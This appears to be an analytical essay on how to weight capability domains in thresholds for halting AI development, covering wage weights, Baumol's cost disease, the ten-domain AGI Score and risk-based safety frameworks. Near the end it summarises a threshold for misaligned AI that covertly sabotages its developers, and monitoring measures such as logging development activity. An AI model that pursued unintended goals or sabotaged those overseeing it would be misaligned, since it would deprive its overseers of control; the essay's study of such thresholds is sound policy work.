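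Frey reports that the US translation industry grew from $33.5 billion in 2012 to $37 billion in 2021, so buyers were spending more on translation even as demand for human translators weakened. But growth of 10% in nine years is slower than that of the economy as a whole, so translation's share of all spending probably fell. Under the formula above, a falling share would suggest a σ below 1, but changes in income or in the number of documents could also explain it.

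Large language models seem to have made things worse for translators. In June 2024, Michigan Public (2024) reported that the predicted mass loss of translator jobs had not happened. Two years later, the Financial Times' *How AI has de-skilled translation* reported that translators' share of US employment was down almost 20% from its peak, and that their typical pay was now consistently below the average for the whole economy. Because both employment share and relative pay have fallen, translation's wage weight has probably fallen by more than 20%. These figures cover only employees, but freelancers were also affected, as the number of new translation projects on the main online marketplaces fell by almost half in the two years after ChatGPT's launch.

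Much of the remaining work is post-editing, in which a person corrects a machine's draft. A Czech subtitler told the Financial Times that a large agency had cut its rate from $5 per minute of video for translation to $1.50 for post-editing. Another translator said agencies in her field had cut their rates per word by about half.

The Chinese news report *AI抢走翻译员“饭碗”？* (樊, 2026) quotes Peng Tianyang, who heads a translation school in Beijing, as saying that companies deliver nearly 30% of translation jobs entirely by machine and use post-editing for about 40%. If the jobs are all the same size and post-editing pays half the old rate, human translators would earn nothing on 30% of the work, half the old rate on 40% and the full rate on the other 30%. Their total pay for the same work would fall by half, and translation's wage weight would fall with it, even though people would still have a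 part in 70% of the jobs.

The output of China's translation industry fell in 2025, but the official count leaves out technology companies that sell AI translation. Part of the apparent fall is therefore spending that moved to those companies. Anyone weighting domains by spending would have to track such moves, or a domain could appear to shrink just because its customers changed supplier.

Qiao, Rui and Xiong (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, compared online freelance markets before and after ChatGPT's launch. Translators' work volume and earnings fell, while those of web developers rose, though both occupations were exposed to AI. Cheaper help with code may have led clients to order more websites, as expected in a domain with a high σ.

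A weight that rose in the early years of language models could fall later, and nobody setting a threshold in 2023 could have known when. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (Chin, Kala and colleagues, 2026) analysed job postings on Upwork and found that web development's share fell by 1.98 percentage points between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, the largest drop of any category. The data cover postings, not earnings. Mobile development's share also rose by 2.27 points over the same period, so some of the drop may reflect a change in what clients want built.

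Language models are not the only cause of these changes. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) reports that the decline began earlier, and it rates translation among the most exposed occupations. Language models' effects on workers as a whole also look small so far. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) ruled out effects on earnings larger than 2% in Denmark two years after ChatGPT's launch. Translators have been hit unusually hard, so they are a poor guide to the average worker. The cause makes no difference to the weights, though, because a statistician who recalculated wage shares this year would lower translation's weight whether the reason was ChatGPT, Google Translate or a fall in international trade.

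### Baumol's cost disease

The economist William Baumol described the general pattern in 1967. Sectors whose productivity rises quickly, such as farming and manufacturing, often shrink as a share of GDP, while slower sectors take up a growing share. A haircut takes about as long as it did a century ago, but a hairdresser's pay has to keep up with pay in other jobs or nobody would do the work, so haircuts get more expensive relative to food and clothes. This is Baumol's cost disease, and in the spending formula it occurs when σ is below 1.

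Aghion and colleagues apply it to automation. In their model, the economy consists of many tasks. Labour does the tasks that nobody has automated, and capital (machines, including computers) does the others. The tasks are complements, like the links of a chain, so the weakest ones limit total output. The ratio of spending on automated tasks to spending on human tasks is

R = (β / (1 − β))^(1/σ) × (K / L)^((σ − 1)/σ),

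where β is the fraction of tasks that machines do, K is the amount of capital and L the amount of labour. As automation spreads, β rises and pushes R up. As capital accumulates, automated goods become cheaper, and if σ is below 1 this pushes R down. The automated share of the economy depends on which effect is stronger.

With σ at 0.5, the formula simplifies to R = (β / (1 − β))² × L / K. Suppose machines do 90% of tasks and there are 162 units of capital for every unit of labour. R is then 81 / 162, or one half, so automated tasks receive a third of all spending. If automation reaches 95% and the amount of capital doesn't change, R rises to about 2.2 and the automated share to 69%. But if capital also grows to 722 units per unit of labour, R is one half again, and the automated share of spending is still a third even though machines now do half of the tasks that had been left to humans.

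In Aghion and colleagues' main example, the same fraction of the remaining tasks is automated every year. Machines eventually do almost everything, but the automated share of GDP levels off at around one-third and workers still earn about two-thirds. People do fewer and fewer of the tasks, but the ones they still do are essential and expensive. Each sector that is already automated keeps losing share of GDP, and the automated total stays level only because newly automated tasks are added to it.

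A threshold set at half of current spending would never be met in that economy, even with 99% of tasks automated. Aghion and colleagues chose a path of automation that would produce stable shares. They don't present it as a forecast, and they say economists don't know enough to predict the real path. With σ above 1, the automated share would keep growing. Still, their example shows that near-total automation can coexist with a small share of spending, so current spending is an unsafe basis for a halt.

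### A threshold that AI never reaches

Wage weights that are recalculated every year can fail in the same way under much simpler assumptions. Suppose AI takes over a quarter of the human wage bill each year, and by the following year all the displaced pay has moved to new work that AI can't yet do. The work AI learned earlier drops out of the wage bill, so its score is 25% every year and never reaches a threshold of one half.

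Suppose the official had frozen the weights in the year before automation began. If automation affects the original tasks evenly, a quarter of what remains of them is automated each year, so the score after n years is 1 − 0.75ⁿ.

| Years of automation | Score with current weights | Score with base-year weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 25% |
| 2 | 25% | 44% |
| 3 | 25% | 58% |
| 4 | 25% | 68% |

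With frozen weights, the system passes one half in the third year. The AI and the economy are identical in both columns.

A small share of spending is poor evidence that a technology is unimportant. Little of a modern economy's spending goes on farm machinery, yet almost everyone who works outside farming can do so because those machines produce cheap food. Coey (2025) makes the same argument about AI. A sector's share can fall because its output has become so abundant that the price has plummeted, so a small share can go with a transformed economy. This weakens one possible defence of the current weights, which is that if people keep finding new work at the same total pay, the technology may not be important enough to justify a halt.

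A finance ministry that wants to know how much of this year's pay is exposed to AI should use this year's wages as weights, and a steady 25% would be alarming. But the ministry should treat that figure as the rate at which AI takes over work each year. Measuring how much AI has taken over in total requires a record of the work that has already disappeared from the payroll.

Dangerous skills already have small wage weights, and recalculating the weights could shrink them further. If AI makes it cheap to find security flaws, many more people would gain access to that skill, but its weight could fall unless demand for security work grew fast enough to make up for lower pay.

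### Freezing the weights

The simplest remedy is to put a date in the rule. A threshold of "90% of 2025 economic roles", for example, refers to the jobs that existed in 2025, so the target doesn't move when AI makes those jobs cheap, and no official has to decide each year what counts as work. In the example above, AI would reach 90% after about eight years.

A wage threshold can become nearly meaningless if it doesn't specify the date of the wages it counts. *Beyond the AI Hype*, from the European think tank CFG, describes a definition of transformative AI under which AI would account for most full-time jobs worldwide or over half of total world wages. AI doesn't earn wages, and once it does a job, the human wages for that job disappear from the total. The wage condition makes sense only if "world wages" refers to the wages people earned before AI took over the work.

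*AGI Is an Economic Term, Not a Computer Science Term*, a post on the blog 4gravitons, compares AGI to the word processor, and the analogy supports a frozen list. Producing documents once took a great deal of labour, much of it by specialised typists, and the word processor took over enough of their tasks to change what offices do. AGI could be a similar product that covers many more of the tasks people do today. On this view, the definition can reasonably refer to the work of one period, because a product replaces the work that exists when it arrives.

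However, a frozen list misses new kinds of work, and it misses more every year. In the example, 68% of all pay after four years goes to work that didn't exist in the base year, so the official would be measuring AI against work that earns less than a third of all pay.

New work is already appearing. Teutloff, Einsiedler and colleagues estimate in *Winners and losers of generative AI* that freelance demand for building AI chatbots nearly tripled after ChatGPT's launch, while demand for writing and translation fell 20–50% below its expected trend. Humlum and Vestergaard also find new tasks in Danish workplaces, such as overseeing AI and integrating it into other systems.

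Some of the change is harder to see because it consists of old tasks in new combinations. Chin and colleagues find that AI-related projects on Upwork more often combine tasks that clients rarely requested together before generative AI. These projects also have fixed-price budgets about 52% higher than other projects in the same category and month. A list of 2025 tasks might include every component of such a project without testing whether an AI can combine them. Chin and colleagues work for OpenAI and Upwork, which both benefit if AI creates work for freelancers, but they measured the change in task combinations fairly directly, by counting them in job postings.

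How quickly a frozen list goes out of date depends on the pace of change. Togelius's time traveller is an extreme case, in which a modern language model would score close to zero if domains were weighted by medieval work. A list from 2025 will probably serve for a few years, but a treaty meant to last for decades would need a way to replace its list.

### Updating the weights without losing the past

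Chaining is a way to update the list and still remember what AI has already taken over. Statistical offices use a similar method to measure economic growth over long periods, because the goods people buy keep changing. Each year, officials measure the share of the current human wage bill that AI has newly learned to earn, and call it r. They then multiply together the shares that were left to humans:

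chained score = 1 − (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂)…(1 − rₙ)

If r is 25% every year, the chained score after three years is 1 − 0.75³, or 58%. That equals the base-year score only because AI automates old and new work at the same rate in this example. AI could instead automate the original jobs first, or each year automate the new jobs that had appeared since the year before.

| What AI takes over, at 25% of the wage bill a year | Current weights after three years | Base-year weights | Chained weights |
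|---|---|---|---|
| Old and new work evenly | 25% | 58% | 58% |
| Original jobs first | 25% | 75% | 58% |
| The newest jobs first | 25% | 25% | 58% |

The bottom row shows the most serious problem with a frozen list. If AI were best at the jobs that grow up around AI, such as building chatbots, the base-year score could stay at 25% for as long as this continued, even though a quarter of all pay moved every year. Chaining would capture this shift. In the middle row, however, the original workforce has lost three-quarters of its jobs, and the base-year score describes those workers' position better than chaining does.

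A chained score is harder to explain to the public, because a score of 58% doesn't mean that AI does 58% of the work in any real economy, past or present. The score also depends on measuring r correctly every year, since an error in any year stays in the total permanently.

A bigger problem with both frozen and chained weights is that ordinary progress adds up. If technology takes over only 2% of the remaining work each year, both scores pass one half after 35 years. Few people would say that AGI had arrived in such an economy, where workers had decades to adjust and no single machine was remarkable. A time limit would help, such as requiring the score to pass one half within five years of the base date. At 2% a year it would reach only about 10% by then, while at 25% a year it would reach 76%. To protect people who can't easily retrain, the limit would have to be much shorter than a working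 life. The rule would then measure the speed of change as well as its extent.

### Asking what AI could do after the economy adjusts

Another remedy is to say that AI meets the definition only if it can still do more than half of the valuable work after people have moved to new jobs and prices have settled. Farm machinery fails this test because people found plenty of work that it couldn't do, so this remedy avoids the absurd result for the harvester. An AI system that could also do the new jobs would pass.

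This comes closest to what most people mean by general ability, but it works badly as a trigger because nobody can test a system on jobs that don't exist yet. Officials could wait for the economy to adjust and then measure, but by then the system would have been in use for years, so a halt would come too late. They would also have to choose between counting tasks and counting spending. In the economy that Aghion and colleagues describe, AI could be doing almost every task while automated work accounted for only a third of GDP, so it would meet a threshold based on tasks but not one based on spending.

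Testers could partly check in advance whether people will keep finding new paid work. They could give a system the newest kinds of paid work, such as freelance projects that combine tasks in unfamiliar ways, and compare how quickly it and experienced workers learn them. If people learn much faster, pay will probably keep moving to new work, as it did when workers left farming. If the system learns just as fast, displaced workers will have few new jobs to move into, and a fixed list of old jobs would understate how much of the economy AI could take over.

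## The ten-domain AGI score, which counts every domain equally

Economic weights shift whenever prices and jobs do. A threshold can avoid this by testing mental abilities, which don't depend on either. The best-known proposal of this kind is the "AGI Score" in *A Definition of AGI* by Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025). They define AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. The score runs from 0% to 100%, and 100% means AGI.

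Hendrycks and colleagues base their list of abilities on Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, which psychologists developed over more than a century by giving people many different tests and recording which results rise and fall together. Most major intelligence tests now follow it. Reynolds (2025), who criticises the AGI Score in *From Checklists to Clusters*, describes the theory as having three layers. The bottom layer contains dozens of narrow skills, the middle layer about sixteen broad abilities, and the top layer a single general factor called *g*, which reflects the tendency of people who do well on one test to do well on others. Hendrycks and colleagues take ten domains from the middle layer and give each 10% of the total. They leave out physical skills such as movement and touch.

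| Domain (10% each) | What the tests cover | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | From recognising letters to composing text | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | From arithmetic to calculus | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Logic, new rules, planning, other people's beliefs | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | Holding and changing information in mind | 2% | 4% |
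| Long-term memory storage | Learning new things and keeping them | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling knowledge fluently and accurately | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Understanding and producing images and video | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm, music | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | Doing simple tasks quickly | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

Hendrycks and colleagues' project website still listed only these two models in August 2026, so the latest published score, 57%, dates from 2025 and is several generations of models old. In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025), one of the researchers forecast a 50% chance that a publicly released model will score above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. Khoja writes in an undated note to a reposting of that essay that the latest models have made him more confident, but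 he gives no new score.

Part of the reason may be that scoring a model takes manual work. The paper describes tasks instead of supplying a fixed dataset, and a grader checks each one with the best tests available at the time. This keeps the score from going out of date as tests become too easy. But two graders can then publish different totals for the same model, so a treaty would have to name an official grader.

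### What a 100% threshold does to the weights

Hendrycks and colleagues say they chose equal weights "to prioritize breadth". They concede that other weightings could be reasonable and that their results depend on the choice. They also warn that the total can mislead, because a system could score 90% with zero for memory storage and still be severely limited by a kind of amnesia. They therefore recommend publishing the ten separate scores along with the total.

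If the required share of the total, q, is 100%, any set of positive weights gives the same result, because a system reaches 100% only with full marks in every domain. But 100% would be a strange threshold for triggering a halt. A system with full marks on everything except rhythm, which counts for 1% of the total, would never trigger it.

Weights begin to matter once the threshold q is below 100%. With ten equal weights, a system that scores zero in any domain fails every threshold above 90%, because its total can't exceed 90%. At a threshold of 80%, a system could score zero in two domains and still pass with full marks in the other eight. At 90% or below, no set of weights can guarantee that a system with a zero in one domain fails, because every domain would need a weight above 10% and the weights would add up to more than 100%. A drafter who wants to guarantee some competence in every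 domain at these thresholds would have to add a minimum score for each.

### Where one domain ends and the next begins

Equal weighting gives a topic more influence when a list divides it more finely, as in the earlier example of bookkeeping and auditing. In the AGI Score, long-term memory counts for 20% of the total because storage and retrieval are separate domains. In the version of CHC theory that Reynolds uses, the two form one broad ability.

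Suppose we merge storage and retrieval and give the resulting nine domains equal weight. GPT-5 scores 0% on storage and 40% on retrieval, so it scores 20% on the merged domain. Its percentages in the other eight domains add up to 530, so its overall score is (530 + 20) / 9, or 61.1%. GPT-4 gets (230 + 20) / 9, or 27.8%. GPT-5 would therefore pass a 60% threshold with nine domains but fail it with the original ten.

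Dividing the domains more finely moves the result the other way. The ten domains contain 47 separately scored parts, including ten for speed and two for retrieval. If each part counted equally, speed would make up 21% of the total and retrieval 4%. GPT-5 would score about 54%, and GPT-4 would stay at 27%.

Hendrycks and colleagues weight the abilities within each domain unequally. Within reasoning, discovering hidden rules from examples counts for 4% of the total score and planning for 1%. Planning counts as much as keeping a beat and a quarter as much as transcribing speech. This weighting may be harmless in a list of human mental abilities, but anyone worried about AI systems that pursue long-term goals would want planning to count for much more.

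*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) also starts from CHC theory, but it measures cognitive generality as an equally weighted average of four domains: quantitative, fluid (solving unfamiliar problems), visual and verbal reasoning. It evaluates memory and speed separately. On the four closest domains in the table above (mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, vision, and reading and writing), GPT-5 averages 78% and GPT-4 25%. The two lists match only approximately, and the paper itself gives each domain a mark of 0, 0.5 or 1. Still, leaving out the domains where GPT-5 is weak raises its score by about 20 points.

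In *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues (2026) reduce the ten domains to two, fluid reasoning and accumulated knowledge, so that they can analyse mathematically how people and AI affect each other. Burnell and colleagues also list ten faculties, one of which is social cognition. Hendrycks and colleagues spread social skill across several domains, and the part that tests it most directly, understanding other people's beliefs, counts for 2% of the total score.

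All these divisions are defensible, so it is hard to call any one set of equal weights neutral. But CHC theory gives the list some protection against bias. Aguilera Briones points out that the theory fixed the ten-domain structure before anyone tested an AI system on it, so a system can't pass by excelling at a favourable selection of domains, and nobody can narrow the list later without declaring a revision. This protects only the choice of domains, because the theory doesn't settle how to adapt the tests to machines, set the weights or certify the result.

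### Equal weights with unequal influence

A domain's stated weight also differs from its influence on which system scores higher. Suppose a group of systems scores anywhere from 20% to 90% in mathematics but between 50% and 55% in speed. If both domains weigh the same, mathematics decides nearly all of the ranking. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, makes this point about equal weights in general, drawing on a standard result in educational testing. The influence of domain i on the differences in total score S is

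share of influence = wᵢ × Cov(sᵢ, S) / Var(S).

Var(S) measures how widely the total scores vary between systems, and Cov(sᵢ, S) measures how much the domain's scores rise and fall with those totals. The domains' shares add up to 100%. When there are only two systems, a domain's share is the fraction of the gap between their totals that comes from that domain.

GPT-5 scores 30 points higher than GPT-4. Reasoning accounts for 7 of those points, mathematics and hearing for 6 each, vision for 4, reading and writing (a single domain) for 4, working memory for 2 and knowledge for 1. The two models score the same in storage, retrieval and speed. Reasoning therefore accounts for 23% of the gap and knowledge for 3%, although each has a weight of 10% in the score.

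These shares can change quickly. If one developer solved long-term memory storage and its rivals didn't, its system could lead theirs by up to 10 points in a domain that now has no influence on the ranking. But storage already affects whether systems reach a fixed threshold, because every system scores zero there and so loses 10 points.

A weakness in one domain can also lower scores in others. Khoja and Hiscott report that the best models score 15 to 40 points higher on Raven's Progressive Matrices, a visual reasoning test, when they get a written description of each puzzle instead of the picture. They conclude that perception probably limits the models more than logic does. Poor vision therefore lowers a system's scores in reasoning and visual working memory (4% of the total), as well as in the visual domain. Better vision could raise GPT-5's total by much more than the 6 points it lacks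 in the visual domain.

### Weighting abilities by their importance in people

In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds argues that equal weighting is itself a strong claim, since it treats all abilities as equally important. A slow system can still learn and reason given time, he says, but one that can't retain anything new can't build on its experience. He proposes weighting each domain by how central it is to intelligence:

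wᵢ = λgᵢ + (1 − λ)tᵢ

Here gᵢ is the domain's *g*-loading, which measures how closely people's results in that domain follow the general factor, and tᵢ is a judgement about how many other abilities depend on that domain. Reynolds scales each set of numbers to add up to 1. He lets λ range from 0.6 to 0.9, so the human data always count for more than the judgement, and asks testers to report how the score changes across that range. He describes his weights below as illustrative and open to revision.

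| Domain | Equal weight | Reynolds's weight | Change in GPT-5's total, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-the-spot reasoning | 10% | 14% | +2.8 |
| General knowledge | 10% | 13% | +2.7 |
| Mathematics | 10% | 13% | +3.0 |
| Reading and writing | 10% | 12% | +2.0 |
| Working memory | 10% | 12% | +0.8 |
| Visual processing | 10% | 8% | −0.8 |
| Auditory processing | 10% | 8% | −1.2 |
| Long-term memory storage | 10% | 7% | 0 |
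| Long-term memory retrieval | 10% | 7% | −1.2 |
| Speed | 10% | 6% | −1.2 |

These changes raise GPT-5's score from 57% to 63.9% and GPT-4's from 27% to 29.8%. The scores rise, even though Reynolds's theory of intelligence is stricter, because current models are strong in the academic abilities he weights heavily.

Reynolds's weights also penalize the failure he complains of less than equal weights do. A system that scores zero on storage and full marks everywhere else gets 93% under his weights, compared with 90% under equal weights. This is probably because his weights come from human data. A *g*-loading describes how people differ from one another, and almost every healthy adult can remember what happened yesterday. An ability that everyone has can be indispensable and still do little to explain why some people score higher than others. *g*-loadings are therefore a poor measure of how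 important an ability is for a machine that may lack it altogether. Reynolds acknowledges that his weights rest on correlations in people, and he would add evidence from experiments that weaken or strengthen one ability in an AI system and measure the effect on the others.

He relies on a second proposal to deal with memory. A single test session can't distinguish lasting ability from temporary ability, so he would test systems again after a delay or under harder conditions. One of his three measures tracks whether a system still knows, without notes, what testers taught it in an earlier session. Another tracks whether it makes fewer mistakes over repeated attempts. The third compares the shape of the ten-domain profile before and after the change in conditions, as (1 + r̄) / 2, where r̄ is the average correlation between the original profile and the later ones. Correlation ignores the overall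 level, so a system whose ten scores all fell by half would still get a perfect 1 on this third measure. The test of durable learning looks more useful, since it measures the missing ability directly.

### Averages that penalise weak domains

Changing how the scores are combined has a larger effect than Reynolds's weights do. Fourati's alternative averages make weak domains count for more as the exponent p gets lower. They give the following results for the two models.

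| Way of combining the ten scores | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean (p = 1) | 27% | 58% |
| p = 0.5 | 16% | 50% |
| Geometric mean (p = 0) | 0% | 16% |
| Harmonic mean (p = −1) | 0% | 0% |
| Fourati's combined measure | 7% | 24% |

The arithmetic mean for GPT-5 is one point above the published total because Fourati used an earlier figure of 58%. His combined measure is the average height of the curve from p = −1 to p = 1. He prefers it to using any single exponent because the arithmetic mean hides failures and the harmonic mean falls almost to zero when one domain scores zero.

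Using Reynolds's weights instead of equal ones changes GPT-5's score by 7 points, and merging the two memory domains changes it by 4. Using the geometric mean instead of the arithmetic mean changes it by 42. More extreme weights could produce any score from 0% to 100%, because GPT-5 has full marks in two domains and zero in another, but nobody in this debate proposes putting all the weight on one domain.

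The 16% depends heavily on how zeros are handled. GPT-5's zero for storage would normally make its geometric mean zero too. Fourati avoids this by replacing zeros with a floor of one millionth of full marks. With the current domain scores, that floor gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of about 15%. A floor of 1% would give about 39%, even though no one could use a memory test to distinguish a score of zero from either floor.

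Fourati also simulates a future model identical to GPT-5 except that its storage score is 30% instead of 0%. On the current figures, this would raise the arithmetic mean by 3 points, to 60%, and the geometric mean to 54%. If a halt depended on the geometric mean, one moderate advance in memory could take a system from well below a 50% threshold to above it with little warning for officials, whereas the arithmetic mean would have been close to the threshold for some time.

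Two versions of GPT-5 scored about 18% and 10% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract puzzles. Fourati supports the combined measure by noting that its score for GPT-5, 24%, is closer to these results than the arithmetic mean, 58%. GPT-4's 7% is similarly close to its 6% on a set of difficult reasoning questions. This evidence is weak because it covers only two models, compares each with a different test, and assumes that a percentage of puzzles solved should equal a percentage of human ability. Easier puzzles would have raised the test scores and made the arithmetic mean look right.

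His deeper argument is about compensation, which the AGI Score already limits in one way. Each domain counts for at most 10%, so a system far better than any person at mathematics earns no more for it than one that matches a well-educated adult. Ordinary competence in nine domains can still make up for a weakness in the tenth, as in Hendrycks and colleagues' own example of a 90% score. They also compare intelligence to an engine whose weakest part limits its power, which fits poorly with a score that adds the domains together.

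How much a missing ability limits a system also depends on whether something else can do the job. Developers compensate for the lack of long-term storage by giving models very long context windows (the amount of text a model can take in at once), and they reduce invented facts by connecting models to search tools. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions". They consider these workarounds expensive and expect long contexts to fail on tasks that need weeks of accumulated experience. Excluding workarounds makes sense for measuring what a model can do by itself, but less sense for a halt meant to prevent danger, because an attacker can give the model a notebook and a search engine and use the combination.

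### When the choice of weights stops mattering

Weights may deserve less attention than they get. The statistician Howard Wainer (*Estimating Coefficients in Linear Models*, 1976) and the psychologist Robyn Dawes (*The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, 1979) argued that when several indicators correlate positively, adding them up with equal weights predicts an outcome about as well as using carefully estimated weights. If systems that are good at mathematics are also good at reading, moving weight from one to the other changes their total scores little.

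The size of the effect is easy to work out in a simple case. Suppose all the domains vary by the same amount and every pair of them has the same correlation, ρ. The correlation between two totals, one using weights w and the other weights v, is

r = (ρ + (1 − ρ)Σwᵢvᵢ) / √[(ρ + (1 − ρ)Σwᵢ²)(ρ + (1 − ρ)Σvᵢ²)].

When r is close to 1, the two sets of weights rank systems in nearly the same order. The middle column below compares equal weights with Reynolds's weights across the ten domains. The last column compares the wage weights with the risk weights from the invented four-domain example of accounting, teaching, cyberattack and pathogen design.

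| Correlation between domains (ρ) | Equal weights and Reynolds's weights | Wage weights and risk weights |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.96 | 0.13 |
| 0.3 | 0.99 | 0.56 |
| 0.6 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 1.00 | 0.96 |

The defence succeeds almost completely in Reynolds's dispute with Hendrycks and colleagues. Their weights are so similar that they would rank systems in much the same order even if abilities in different domains were uncorrelated. GPT-5 ranks above GPT-4 under any weights, because it does at least as well in every domain. But wage and risk weights fall on different domains, so their rankings agree closely only if abilities are very strongly correlated.

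The defence also applies only to how systems rank, whereas a halt depends on whether a system's score reaches a set level. GPT-5 ranks ahead of GPT-4 under both equal weights and Reynolds's weights, but with q at 60% it passes only under Reynolds's. Officials could reduce this problem by choosing the weights first and then setting q to match, for instance at the score of a reference system that everyone agreed was close to dangerous.

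Early research on whether AI abilities rise together was encouraging for equal weights. As Reynolds recounts in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, Ilić and Gignac (2024) examined 591 models on 12 tests and found that scores on all the tests were positively correlated, with a strong general factor like the one in people. But the more specific groups of abilities beneath that factor had no clear interpretation. The ten-domain score borrows its groups from people, and the study doesn't establish that an AI system's abilities divide the same way.

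Later preliminary work by Krakauer (2026), cited by Reynolds, found a weaker pattern across four benchmarks. Among models from 2023 and 2024, a single common factor accounted for 92% of the variation. If every pair of benchmarks were equally correlated, that would mean a correlation of about 0.9, as in the bottom row of the table. After reasoning models arrived, which work through a problem at length before answering, the share fell to 64%, and a second factor became more than half as important as the first. Two pairs of benchmarks with a perfect correlation within each pair and a correlation of only 0.28 between the pairs would produce those figures. Krakauer warns that four benchmarks are too few to confirm a second factor. Still, a structure that changed this much in about two years is an unreliable basis for a rule meant to last.

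The correlations also depend on which models are sampled. They will be strong in a sample that includes both small old models and large new ones, because the large ones are better at nearly everything. A halt concerns the few most capable systems at a given moment, and differences among those may depend more on what each developer chose to train. In Fourati's comparison of Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 17 benchmarks, models with similar averages differed sharply in how evenly they performed, which is consistent with this.

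Long-term memory storage is the clearest exception to the pattern. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5, mathematics rose from 40% to 100% of full marks and reasoning from 0% to 70%, while storage stayed at zero. Khoja and Hiscott say this is because developers build models that stop learning once training ends. They expect ordinary engineering to close most of the other gaps but think storage will need a breakthrough. If they are right, storage won't rise steadily with the other nine domains, and we can't use the total for those domains to predict when storage will improve.

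Dangerous skills could arrive before AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues define AI that can engineer a pandemic or run a cyberwarfare campaign separately from AGI, and they expect that such systems could come before or after it. The ten domains don't test either skill directly, so a halt triggered by the AGI Score would stop these systems only if their general abilities crossed the threshold first.

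## Risk weighting in AI safety frameworks and in the ozone treaty

A halt meant to prevent disasters can be triggered by direct tests for dangerous abilities instead of by a rise in a general score. There are three main ways to do this.

A system meets the any-one rule when its ability in any listed dangerous domain reaches that domain's limit. Graded weighting keeps the weighted sum but sets each weight by expected harm, the probability of a disaster times its size. A definition by power is based on what an ability would let its holder control, even if nobody can name the disaster that would follow.

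AI companies mostly use any-one rules. Anthropic published the first safety framework of this kind in September 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, 11 other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, and laws in California, New York and the European Union build on them.

### How OpenAI chooses dangers and sets levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three categories of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. To join the list, a danger has to pass five tests:

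- There is a plausible route from the AI's ability to the harm.
- Testers can measure the ability.
- The harm is severe, meaning that thousands of people die or suffer grave injuries, or that the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars.
- The harm is new, in the sense that people could not cause it in the same way with the tools of 2021.
- The harm is immediate, or nobody could realistically undo it.

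These tests work like weights in a sum, because they determine which dangers have a limit. OpenAI removed persuasion from the list in April 2025 because persuasion did not fit the criteria. It also moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a second list, the Research Categories, which it studies without setting limits. One reason was that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons work without classified information.

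Each tracked category has two levels.

| Category | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known threat | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological threat from start to finish without human help |
| Cybersecurity | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of valuable security flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
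| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher in 2024 a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant | Outperforms human research scientists, or makes a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |

At High, OpenAI must protect the model with strong security controls while developing it. For biology and cybersecurity, it must also have safeguards against misuse before release. At Critical, the framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls good enough for that level. This applies whether or not OpenAI plans to release the model. OpenAI first used the Critical level in September 2026, for the cyber abilities of its model Astra, according to its *Path to Astra*.

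A model that falls just short of High in all three categories triggers nothing, although it may be more dangerous overall than a model that barely reaches High in one category.

The halt is also weaker than the one in most treaty proposals, because OpenAI decides when it ends. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results and recommends what to do, and it can rely on its own judgement as well as the scores. OpenAI's leadership then makes the decision, and a committee of the board oversees it.

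### Anthropic's plans and its advice to the industry

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, has four thresholds, two of which concern chemical and biological weapons. A system crosses the lower of these two if it significantly helps people with a basic technical education to make and use weapons that could cause a catastrophe. It crosses the higher one if it can replace the world's few hundred leading specialists in developing new weapons whose effects could be at least as bad as COVID-19.

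A system crosses the threshold for misaligned AI (AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend) when people rely on it heavily, it has access to sensitive assets, and it is moderately good at acting independently and covertly. Together, these conditions make it plausible that the system could commit sabotage that leads to a later catastrophe. The threshold depends partly on how people use the system, so the same model could cross it inside an AI company but not in a school, even though a score based on ability alone would be the same in both places.

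The remaining threshold covers AI that automates or dramatically speeds up the work of top research teams in fields such as energy, weapons and AI itself. Anthropic currently tests this only for AI research. A model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost (within a factor of five). Anthropic would also treat the threshold as crossed if AI progress reached double its normal rate and automation was plausibly a substantial cause.

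Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. Anthropic gives the example of a year in which computation grows threefold and algorithms become three times as efficient, a ninefold gain in total. At double the rate, the gain in a year would be 9 × 9, or 81-fold, which is much harder to achieve than doubling each researcher's output.

For each threshold, Anthropic lists the measures it plans to take regardless of what its competitors do and those it recommends for the whole industry. Once a model can automate AI research, Anthropic plans to log all critical development activity, use AI to search the logs for problems, and publish a Risk Report that at least one outside expert has reviewed. It recommends a much stricter standard for the industry, under which a developer should make a strong argument that nobody, including users backed by powerful states and the company's own chief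 executive, could use the model to cause a catastrophe, and that the model is unlikely to cause one by itself.

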